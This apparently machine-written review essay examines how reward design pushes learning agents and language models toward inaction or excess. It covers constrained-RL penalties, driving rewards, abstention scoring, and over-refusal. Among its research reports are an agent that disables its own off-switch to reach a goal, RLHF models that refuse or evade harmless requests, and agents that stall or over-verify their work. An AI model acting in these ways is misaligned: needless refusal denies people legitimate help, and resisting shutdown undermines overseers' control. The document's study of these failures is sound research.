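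A learning agent seldom knows D or K. Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent track the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far and use the gap between them as the penalty. In a grid with a lava pit, large fixed penalties slowed learning and small ones produced unsafe policies, while the estimated penalty gave a good balance between learning speed and safety. But their theory assumes that an agent which never ends the episode accumulates unlimited negative reward. It also doesn't distinguish between safe endings, so a robot that can return to its depot can minimise the probability of a fall without delivering anything.

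### A harm budget instead of a penalty

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a budget d for acceptable average harm H, and the policy should maximise average reward while staying within that budget. Massiani and colleagues show with a two-action example that a fixed penalty cannot generally do this.

The delivery robot has the same problem. Suppose the designer allows falls in at most 2 percent of episodes. Careful crossings end in a fall 5 percent of the time, so the best policy within that limit crosses carefully in 40 percent of episodes and waits in the rest. If the fall penalty is just below 130, crossing every time scores highest but exceeds the limit. If the penalty is just above 130, waiting every time scores highest. At exactly 130, careful crossing and waiting both return 0, so every mixture of them scores the same and the reward doesn't favour crossing in 40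 percent of episodes.

The usual method adjusts the penalty during training. The adjustable penalty is a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, and training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average reward and its average harm H.
2. Update the policy to increase reward minus λ times harm.
3. Replace λ with λ + α(H − d), or with zero if the result is negative.

The step size α sets how quickly the penalty changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. The policy keeps causing too much harm if λ responds too slowly and becomes over-cautious if λ responds too strongly.

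*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains why the penalty weight λ overshoots. Step 3 adds up past violations, so λ keeps rising as long as harm exceeds the budget. λ therefore peaks just as harm returns to the budget, and it then pushes harm further down.

With α = 500, a delivery robot that always crosses carefully raises λ by 500 × 0.03 = 15 per update. Suppose λ has reached 190 by the time the policy stops crossing. Harm is then zero, and λ falls by only 500 × 0.02 = 10 per update. The robot therefore waits for six updates before crossing breaks even again, and it doesn't practise crossing during them.

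λ can decrease by at most αd per update, so it can never decrease if the budget d is zero, and it recovers slowly if the budget is small. If a policy early in training falls in 40 percent of episodes, one update raises λ by 190, and undoing that takes 19 updates without a fall.

Stooke and colleagues propose a remedy borrowed from industrial controllers, in which λ also responds to the current violation and to how fast harm is changing. On a simulated four-legged robot, this damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. But *Saute RL* (2022) later found no significant difference between this method and the ordinary multiplier, even after much tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal past hazards, both methods scored 2.91, with an average harm of 13.7 for the controller and 16.7 for the ordinary multiplier. Unconstrained training scored 2.96 with a harm of 19.9.

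*Saute RL*'s own method adds the remaining harm budget to the state that the policy observes. On the same task, it cut average harm to 0.22 and still scored 2.81. It therefore removed nearly all the harm while lowering the task score by about 5 percent, so safety does not always require a large loss of performance.

A single multiplier also weights harm equally in every state, which can leave the policy too cautious in safe states and still unsafe in dangerous ones. A neural network can give each state its own multiplier, but it can also spread a high multiplier from a hazard to the safe states around it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct these problems by adding a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and takes effect immediately, before the multiplier has adjusted. The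 paper reports more reward and less harm than existing methods.

### Safety critics that overestimate harm

Many constrained methods estimate future harm with a safety critic, a network that predicts how much harm will follow an action. An underestimate can lead the policy into danger, so conservative safety critics bias their predictions upward. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, argue that this tends to flatten the predictions. If the critic rates every action as dangerous, its predictions no longer show how to reduce the danger, and a high multiplier then discourages action in general.

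The Uncertain Safety Critic instead concentrates the upward bias where the critic's predictions are uncertain. For each recorded action, it estimates how much that example could change the critic's parameters and increases the bias accordingly. It doubles the weight if the predicted harm is above the batch average. After each update, it also moves the most uncertain predictions towards those for similar examples with less uncertainty.

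Bethell and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks. Four involve driving a car to goals or buttons among hazards, one involves reaching with a robot arm, and one involves running below a speed limit. Each cell gives average reward, then average harm:

| Task | Harm budget | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
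| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

Policies trained with the new critic earned more reward than those trained with the conservative one in four of the six tasks. They also exceeded the harm budget in four tasks, so part of their advantage may come from causing more harm. In CarButton2, only the policy trained with the standard critic stayed within the budget, and it earned a third of the reward that an unconstrained agent did.

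These results only partly support the claim that conservative critics cause passivity. The conservative critic earned clearly less reward than the standard critic only in FetchReach, and it earned more in four tasks. A direct measurement in CarGoal2 supports the proposed mechanism more strongly. The error in the direction and steepness of predicted harm was 0.58 for the standard critic, 1.95 for the conservative critic and 0.10 for the new one.

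### Rewarding route completion

The policies described so far weigh reward against a separate measure of harm. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars with a reward in which the main penalty for a collision is losing the progress the car could still have made. They compared it with the reward from Roach, an earlier driving system. Roach's reward adds up terms for matching a desired speed, position and heading, which hand-written rules calculate.

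The Roach reward gives a stopped car the full speed reward at a red light, because the desired speed there is zero. Lights in the CARLA simulator stay red for much longer than they stay green, and some cars learnt to wait through a green light until the next red. In many training runs the cars eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policy still slowed down as it approached a green light.

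A worse failure appeared when Jaeger and colleagues raised the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps in each gradient update of PPO. The driving score runs to 100 and multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction:

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, with many shaped terms | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL, mainly route completion | 21 | 38 |

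With the larger mini-batch and the Roach reward, the car stayed still on many routes, which earned it good position and heading rewards. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but had not learnt to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches reduce the randomness that would otherwise help a policy escape a local optimum, but they did not test this explanation separately. If both runs used the same amount of data, the larger batch also meant a quarter as many updates, so the Roach policy may have failed partly because it had too few. However, the CaRL policy improved under the same conditions, so the reward did make a difference.

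The CaRL reward at each step is

r = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × (soft penalties) − T

The soft penalties are factors between 0 and 1 for faults such as speeding or uncomfortable braking. They scale down the car's reward for progress, which is zero when the car is stationary. A collision ends the episode. The terminal penalty T is 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 otherwise. It is kept small because a larger penalty could punish a policy early in training for starting to drive.

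Without discounting or soft penalties, a car that crashes halfway along the route earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns nothing. This reward would fail Knox and colleagues' check that a parked car should outscore one that crashes. It still discourages a car that can drive from crashing, because the car would lose the points for the rest of the route. The deterrent grows with skill, since a beginner that would barely have moved loses little more than the penalty T. But discounting weakens the deterrent. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a car covering a 1-kilometre route at CaRL's average test speed of 16.4 kilometres per hour loses only about 4.6 points of discounted progress by crashing, plus the 1-point penalty.

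The simple reward also worked at a larger scale. With 300 million steps of experience and a mini-batch of 16,384, CaRL scored 64 on the longest6 v2 benchmark, a set of 36 routes with dangerous traffic situations. The original Roach setup scored 22, the best imitation-trained planner 62, and a rule-based planner 73. Most of CaRL's 42-point lead over Roach comes from better training settings and more data, since the simple reward led by only 4 points in the smaller experiment when each reward had its better mini-batch size.

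On nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, CaRL scored 91.3 when other vehicles replayed their recordings and 90.6 when they reacted to the car, compared with 92.8 and 92.1 for the best rule-based planner. The cars had at first driven too aggressively. Each scene lasts 15 seconds, and a car that finished its route early had no more reward to lose. So Jaeger and colleagues added a survival bonus worth 60 of the 100 available points, though this kind of per-step reward can teach a policy to stand still.

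A nuPlan reward that adds up progress, comfort, speed and safety terms raised the scores to 93.9 and 93.1, although this version also trained on twice as much data. The same reward worsened driving in CARLA, where cars got stuck standing still. In nuPlan, a car starts at the speed of the recorded human driver, so it cannot begin by standing still. The starting state can therefore determine whether a policy trained on a shaped reward learns to drive or stays stopped.

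### Caution as the default

Sometimes the designer wants the policy to do nothing unless it has a good reason to act. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the difficulty of listing every kind of harm in advance. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, compared with doing nothing. The agent receives

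R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

Here ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could still get on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. The weight λ is now a fixed number the designer chooses. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. The auxiliary goals can be random, and in one grid as few as five were enough to prevent the side effect.

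The weight λ determines whether the agent acts or stays inactive. In most of the test grids, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can then pursue no other goal, so every Qᵢ drops to zero and the fraction equals 1. The net reward for finishing is therefore 1 − λ. At the default weight of 0.67, this is 0.33, minus any penalties along the way, and the agent finishes. Above 1, the net reward is negative, and the agent never reaches the goal. With a very small weight, the agent finishes but again causes side effects, such as jamming a box in a corner.

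Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ gradually until the agent becomes effective. A designer who starts with an agent that does nothing is less likely to deploy one that is too reckless. Their hidden performance score also supports this order. It gives 1 for finishing the task and subtracts 2 for a side effect, so doing nothing scores 0 while finishing with a side effect scores −1.

In one grid, the agent can reach its goal only by disabling its own off-switch. The designers want it to accept being switched off, so the correct behaviour is inaction. The basic version of the method disabled the switch unless the weight λ exceeded 1, but a weight that high stops it from finishing in the other grids. Measuring side effects more accurately, by looking nine steps ahead with a perfect model, let the agent accept shutdown at a λ of 0.67 and still complete the tasks it could complete harmlessly.

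### Lost performance and untested safety

Some designers accept a large loss of performance in return for less harm. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) argues that a limit on average harm still allows dangerous behaviour in rare situations, and that a self-driving car should not give up safety in those situations to make progress. Its method reduces the weight of the task reward wherever a safety critic predicts danger. In simulated driving, the paper compares this method with a weighted penalty and with Recovery RL, which hands control to a second policy when danger is near.

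| Method | Task reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty | 159.4 | 0.55 |
| Recovery RL | 124.8 | 0.24 |
| Objective Suppression | 83.2 | 0.078 |

Zhou and colleagues' method earned a third less task reward than Recovery RL, a loss they call small. Collisions per 100 points of task reward also fell, from 0.19 to 0.09, so the gain in safety does not come only from driving less. Their constraint depends on the harm expected under the current policy, so it does not rule out every risky state. If two vehicles meet at a narrow corridor, entering is riskier than giving way, and a ban on risky states would keep the car out for good. Under their constraint, the car may enter once it has learnt to negotiate the passage.

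Others object that inactivity is poor evidence of safety. Massiani and colleagues point out that avoiding failure does not imply success at the task. Inactivity can also cause harm. Jaeger and colleagues note that a car that stops at arbitrary places on a highway disrupts traffic and may cause rear-end collisions.

The strength of a safety record depends on how often the policy attempted the task. A robot that waits through 1,000 test episodes has no falls, but the test doesn't show how safely it crosses. If it crosses ten times without falling, its true fall rate could still be as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 crossings without a fall. Similarly, testing an assistant that refuses every request doesn't show how safely it answers. Where waiting is harmless, the designer may reasonably deploy a robot that always waits,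 but any later change that makes it cross more often calls for a new safety test.

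## Language models that learn to refuse, abstain or hedge

A language model can avoid penalties by refusing a request, by answering "I don't know", or by replying so vaguely that nothing in the reply can be wrong. These replies take little skill, and the model can use nearly the same words for any prompt. How often a trained model gives them depends partly on how much reward they earn compared with a real attempt.

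### Raters who rewarded evasion

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran into this problem when it paid crowdworkers to compare pairs of replies, trained a preference model to predict their choices, and used that model's score as the reward. Workers compared some replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, the latter in conversations where they tried to provoke harmful output. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that many early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure.

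The researchers thought that replying "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on the provocative prompts. To give this reply, a model only has to recognise a harmful request, which is easier to learn than being helpful. The data made the problem worse because workers picked the more harmful reply in the provocative conversations, so the model was taught what to avoid but not how to reply skilfully to a harmful request. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

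In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) traced an earlier assistant's evasiveness to crowdworkers, who had rewarded it. After one objectionable request, that assistant could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The researchers wanted an assistant that declines harmful requests but always explains why. In their method, a model replies to a harmful prompt, criticises its reply against one of 16 written principles, and rewrites it. The researchers fine-tune a model on the rewritten replies, then train it by reinforcement learning with a preference model. The preference model learns helpfulness from human choices and harmlessness from the choices of another language model applying the principles.

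Bai and colleagues describe the resulting assistant as virtually never evasive, and crowdworkers found it less harmful than the earlier assistants at the same level of helpfulness. But the test favoured it, because this time the researchers told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Under that instruction, the earlier assistant's harmlessness score fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. Models trained for too long on the new reward became overly harsh or gave stock replies, such as telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

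### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI traditionally trained the models behind ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how much that choice can depend on wording. o3, a model trained this way, fully answered a neutral request for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material, but gave a one-sentence refusal when a request for the same details sounded more suspicious.

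Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the reply instead of the intent. The reward is

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. The safety score is 1 for a reply that complies with the content policy, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score can be high because the reply does what the user asked, or because it explains a refusal well and offers safe alternatives. Here are some invented scores for a request with both legitimate and harmful uses:

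| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-sentence refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General explanation without operational detail | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The one-sentence refusal earns little here because a safe reply keeps only the reward it earned by being helpful. A reward for refusing correctly would give the same refusal the maximum score.

The product also has a weakness, because even a severe violation earns zero rather than a negative reward. If the safety model gave full instructions a score of 1 in 70 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, they would earn 0.7 on average, more than the general explanation earns. The reward therefore depends on a reliable safety model.

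Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in safety training. Human reviewers compared their replies to prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 percent. In a similar comparison of GPT-5 and o3, 90 percent of GPT-5's replies and 85 percent of o3's were rated safe. GPT-5 was rated more helpful in 56 percent of comparisons and o3 in 32 percent. Those two models differ in much more than safety training, so the first comparison is better evidence for safe-completion training.

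An automated grader also scored the helpfulness of safe replies from 1 to 4, with 1 for a bare refusal. In the controlled comparison, helpfulness rose by more than one point on malicious prompts but only slightly on benign and ambiguous ones. The gain therefore came mainly from informative refusals replacing bare ones, and it is weaker evidence on whether the model refused fewer harmless requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

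Kim and Kumar (2026) note in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that safety training often makes models refuse more harmless requests while making them safer on harmful ones. In their own training, the reward for the final answer to a harmful prompt is 1 minus the answer's harmfulness score, so a refusal earns nearly the maximum. A model trained only on harmful prompts could maximise this part of the reward by refusing everything. Kim and Kumar therefore mix in harmless prompts, with a reward for helpfulness, to prevent this.

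The mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the training data affects how a model handles ambiguous prompts. Suppose a model cannot tell whether a certain kind of prompt is harmful. Refusing earns 1 if the prompt is harmful and 0.1 if it is harmless, while answering earns 0 if it is harmful and 0.8 if it is harmless. Refusing then has the higher average reward whenever more than 41 percent of such prompts in the training data are harmful. A model could learn to refuse most of the harmless ones even though the reward scores each reply sensibly.

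### The confidence at which answering pays

On factual questions, the passive reply is "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −w. By the same break-even rule as for the robot, answering pays only if the model's chance c of being right satisfies

c > w ÷ (1 + w)

A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50 percent confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 above 90 percent.

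If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *w* points, and abstaining earns *a* points instead of 0, answering has the higher expected reward only when the model's confidence exceeds (*w* + *a*) ÷ (1 + *w*). The same formula applies to hedging. Suppose a wrong answer loses 1 point and a grader gives half a point for replying "sometime in autumn" to a question about someone's birthday. If that vague reply is certain to be true, naming a date has the higher expected reward only above 75 percent confidence.

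Many tests make the opposite mistake and encourage guessing. They give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this grading helps explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods after training meant to reduce them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining.

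Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40, and the second guesses and gets 8 right. With right-or-wrong grading, the first scores 60 and the second scores 68. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the first still scores 60, but the second scores 36. A developer who chooses between models by right-or-wrong grading will choose the one that guesses.

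Kalai and colleagues want mainstream tests to state a confidence target t in the instructions and to subtract t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. (For a target of 75 percent they list a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) Stating the target lets one model adjust its caution to each question, whereas no single model does best at every target if the target is unstated. They acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out other ways to express uncertainty, such as hedging or asking a question.

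### Training with a reward for abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this scoring to train models with GRPO. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The paper compares this with a two-way reward that gives −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers. When a group of attempts contains only a mix of abstentions and wrong answers, the two-way reward gives every attempt an advantage of zero, while the three-way reward gives the abstentions a positive advantage. When a group also contains a correct answer, that answer gets the highest advantage, and abstaining tends to become less common in such groups during training.

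Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions. These are the CRAG results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, when it could use retrieved documents. The abstention rates are what remains after correct and wrong answers:

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
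| R-Tuning, fine-tuning that adds "I don't know" labels | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The two-way reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention, as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument. The three-way reward halved the wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. On a subset of difficult questions that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5 percent of the time and was wrong the rest of the time.

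Wei and colleagues say that the added abstentions reflect real limits of the model's knowledge, not excessive caution. That is mostly right for these results, but abstaining sometimes lowered accuracy. When Qwen2.5 7B, another small model, had no retrieved documents, its average accuracy across four question sets fell from 22.7 percent with prompting alone to 18.6 percent.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. By the formula above, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 put the threshold for answering at 25, 50 and 75 percent confidence. The abstention rate rose with the reward, from 15.4 to 24.0 to 33.7 percent. Wei and colleagues call the last result excessive. Compared with the neutral reward, the 0.5 reward removed 6.1 points of correct answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones, so about 63 percent of the answers lost, on balance, were correct. That is below the 75 percent threshold,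 so the 0.5 reward favors abstaining on such answers.

Whether this counts as over-caution depends on the evaluation. The main score is correct answers minus wrong ones, with abstentions worth 0. By that measure, the model trained with the neutral reward scores 37.2 and the model trained with the positive reward scores 34.7. If each abstention were worth half a point, the model with the positive reward would score higher, at 51.6 to 49.2.

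The model that abstained most in the study was trained with R-Tuning, which uses no reward. R-Tuning labels a question "I don't know" if none of 256 sampled answers was correct, and fine-tunes the model on those labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside its training data, the R-Tuned model abstained on 91.3 percent of problems and solved 2.4 percent. The model had solved 83 percent before fine-tuning, and the version trained with the three-way reward solved 84.6 percent.

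### Penalties that silence a model

A larger penalty for wrong answers should make a model abstain only where its confidence is below the higher threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found that it can instead make the model abstain everywhere. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on GSM8K problems. When it answered, it was initially right 70.1 percent of the time, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of 2.34. They trained it for 100 steps with penalties on both sides of that value:

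| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy at which answering pays | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% in two runs |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | At least 99% in both runs |

With the largest penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Answering those would have scored higher than abstaining, so this was a failure of learning. At the start of training, abstaining scored better than answering on average, and the model learned to abstain on easy and hard problems alike.

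With a penalty of 2.93, answering also lost score on average at first, but the model passed the required 75 percent accuracy within 40 steps, while it was still answering. With the penalty of 9.38, it needed 90 percent accuracy and reached only 77 to 80 percent before it stopped answering. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between getting better at a task and giving up on it.

An experiment on a logic task tested the role of practice. The model could make an unproved claim for a guaranteed reward, or attempt an answer that a program would check. In nine pairs of runs, attempts initially earned less on average than the claim. One run in each pair rewarded valid attempts, and the other rewarded attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate. The model kept making attempts in five of the nine runs that rewarded validity and in none of the runs with random rewards. This is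 strong evidence that the model kept making attempts in those five runs because it improved, since random rewards gave it nothing to gain from improving.

The practical advice is to reward attempts generously at first and cut the reward once the model has improved. On a harder version of the logic task, a model trained this way kept attempting at least 67 percent of the test items after the cut. When the same model trained under the lower reward from the start, its attempt rate fell to between 4 and 15 percent before partly recovering. For abstention, the equivalent would be to start with a small penalty for wrong answers and raise it later.

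Within ten updates, a model in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* stopped answering questions it could still solve. Its median probability of answering a set of 500 easy questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008, although it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time when forced to answer. The training data also contained hard questions, where answering lowered its score. Without the reward signal from those questions, the probability of answering the easy ones stayed at 1.000. The average reward can hide the collapse, because it rises from a negative value towards zero as the model stops answering.

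When GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, it can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. If seven of eight attempts abstain, a single correct answer has an advantage of 2.65, as in the earlier example of one success in eight, and a single wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. When answers are this rare, the updates therefore favour answering above 50 percent confidence, whatever threshold the designer chose.

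The proposed remedy is to remove abstention from training, so that the model answers every question and reports its confidence. It earns a reward for being correct, plus a score that is highest on average when the reported confidence matches its true chance of being right. After training, the system withholds any answer whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. In three runs, the share of questions answered rose from 47 percent to about 80 percent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. These runs read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they do not show that confidence expressed in words would work as well.

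*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* suggests two reasons why TruthRL escaped this collapse. Its penalty for a wrong answer is only 1, and answering may have earned a positive reward on average in its training data. The second explanation fits the Llama model with retrieved documents, which began with more correct answers than wrong ones. It fits Qwen without documents less well. That model initially gave 30.6 percent correct and 48.1 percent wrong answers on the CRAG test, yet it still answered about a third of the questions after training, so a negative average reward for answering is evidently not enough to make a model stop answering.

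### Agents that refuse or check first

Agents can also earn reward for a needless refusal. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains tool-using agents with a judge model that compares attempts in pairs. Each attempt's reward is its number of wins, with ties counting as half a win. In one published example with a harmless request, an answer based on the files available to the agent earned 2.5, a refusal earned 2.0, and two generic answers earned 1.0 and 0.5. The refusal scored above the group's average of 1.5, so the update would make refusing more likely, even though the judge's instructions favoured helpfulness in borderline cases. This single example does not show how often the trained agent refuses.

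Later training for helpfulness may not remove such caution. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 84 percent of the gains from safety training survived helpfulness training, and that the helpfulness training made the agents only slightly more helpful. The 84 percent figure does not distinguish useful caution from needless caution.

Reward can also make agents less cautious than they should be. *TAP* (2026) studies requests that are usually harmless to carry out directly but cause harm in about 10 percent of episodes. Suppose acting directly earns 1 when it is harmless, and checking first always earns 0.8 because it takes extra steps. Acting directly then has the higher average reward as long as a harmful episode earns more than −1. On all three of the paper's benchmarks, acting directly had the higher average reward. During training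 with GRPO, the agents checked less often and became less safe.

If the harm penalty were large enough to reverse that ranking, an agent that could not recognise the risky cases in advance would do best to check every time, even though nine in ten checks would find nothing wrong. This could explain why some agents ask for needless permission, and a similar calculation could explain why some stop before finishing a task. Both explanations are conjecture, based on this arithmetic rather than on a training experiment.

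## Training rewards that are looser than the evaluation

A strict evaluation counts an attempt as a success only if it meets every requirement. Many training rewards give partial credit, such as a share of the reward for each test that a program passes. A policy trained on partial credit can do most of every task and still fail the evaluation. Training on the strict result would remove this mismatch, but on hard tasks nearly every attempt would earn zero, so the policy would have little to learn from.

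Suppose a coding agent's reward is the share of tests its program passes, and the program now passes 80 percent. If the agent stops, it earns 0.8. If it tries to add the missing feature, success raises the reward to 1, while failure breaks working code and lowers the reward to 0.5. With a success probability p, trying earns more on average only if

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5 > 0.8

or p > 0.6. With an all-or-nothing reward, stopping earns 0, so trying is worthwhile at any chance of success. Partial credit therefore makes stopping early the best policy only when going on has a cost or a risk. Even without one, a policy can learn the easy part and stall there, as Shang and colleagues found with prompts that set one easy and one hard constraint.

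### How often a group teaches nothing

Suppose each attempt at a task passes the strict test with probability q, independently of the others, and training compares G attempts at a time. All of them pass with probability q^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − q)^G. Either way the group is silent and teaches nothing, so the probability of a silent group is

q^G + (1 − q)^G

| Success rate per attempt | Silent groups, G = 8 | Silent groups, G = 32 |
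|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 72% |
| 5% | 66% | 19% |
| 10% | 43% | 3% |
| 20% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | Almost none |
| 95% | 66% | 19% |

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) uses this formula to argue for partial credit on hard tasks. Larger groups also help, but groups of 32 need four times as many attempts per task.

Verma's run is an extreme case: it earned exactly zero for 156 steps, so no group gave a learning signal. Even with only eight attempts per step, that would be 1,248 failures in a row, which puts the success rate below about 0.24 percent at 95 percent confidence. At a rate that low, at least 98 percent of groups of eight give no learning signal.

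An average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. In the run where Verma saw zero reward on about 70 percent of steps, each problem had eight attempts and a pass-or-fail reward. If every problem had been equally hard, the average reward on the remaining steps would have been at most about 0.15. It was 0.48, so the model must have had almost no chance on many problems and a fair chance on others. Partial credit might have helped with the problems it had almost no chance of solving, while the others already gave a usable signal.

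Verma recommends logging the share of silent groups to explain a flat reward curve. He takes mostly silent groups as a sign that the model could still learn but the reward no longer helps it, and varied groups with a high average reward as a sign that the model has little left to gain. But a model that succeeds 95 percent of the time also produces mostly silent groups, so it is better to log all-pass and all-fail groups separately.

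An extra reward that is easy to earn can provide a training signal when every answer is wrong, but it can also teach the wrong thing. Verma describes models that earn a small reward for putting an answer in the required format and a larger one for getting it right. When the problems are too hard, the format score climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. His remedy is to reward the format only when the answer is correct. This prevents the model from earning reward for format alone, but groups with no correct attempts again provide no training signal.

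### A robot agent that kept checking its work

*CaPtain* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to control a simulated robot arm by writing short programs. Each episode allows up to 60 calls to the model, which should end the episode by declaring that it has finished. The simulator's test checks only whether the task's goal is met at the end, such as a bowl resting on a plate. Strict success also requires the declaration, because a robot that never reports completion is of little use.

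The training return distinguishes five endings:

| How the episode ends | Return |
|---|---|
| Solved and declared finished | 1 |
| Solved but not declared | 0.25 |
| Unsolved, and the agent stops without a declaration | 0 |
| Unsolved, and the agent runs out of requests or another budget | −0.1 |
| Declared finished but unsolved | −0.3 |

To discourage wasted effort, training penalizes each request by 0.005 and each physical action by 0.008 once the scene is solved, up to a total of 0.45. Without these penalties, the share of episodes that the agent solved but did not declare solved rose to about 20 percent. Training also ends an episode, with a return of 0.25, when the goal has held for 15 requests without a declaration.

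Training at first improved both measures of success. By round 300, with 256 training episodes per round, success by the simulator's test on 240 held-out episodes had risen from 55.4 to 73.8 percent, and strict success had risen from 52.1 to 67.5 percent. False declarations fell from 17 to 5, but the number of solved episodes without a declaration rose from 8 to 15.

After about round 340, success by the simulator's test held near 65 percent on a smaller set of 80 episodes, while strict success fell from about 60 to 44 percent. The agent still solved the tasks but then kept measuring and photographing the solved scene until it ran out of requests. Fan and colleagues call this over-verification and used the model from round 300 as their final version.

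The returns do not favour this behaviour. Let c be the agent's confidence that the scene is solved, and suppose an unsolved, undeclared episode earns 0. Declaring completion then has a higher average return than never declaring it if

c − 0.3(1 − c) > 0.25c

which gives c > 0.3 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.29. If an unsolved episode would instead run out of requests and earn −0.1, the threshold falls to 0.21.

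The agent can also check again before declaring. If a check lowers the return by 0.005 in a solved scene and always reveals any failure, it is worthwhile until the agent is about 98 percent confident that the scene is solved, because it avoids the −0.3 for a false declaration. The returns therefore favour one careful check, but an agent that keeps checking until its requests run out reduces its return from 1 to 0.25 or less.

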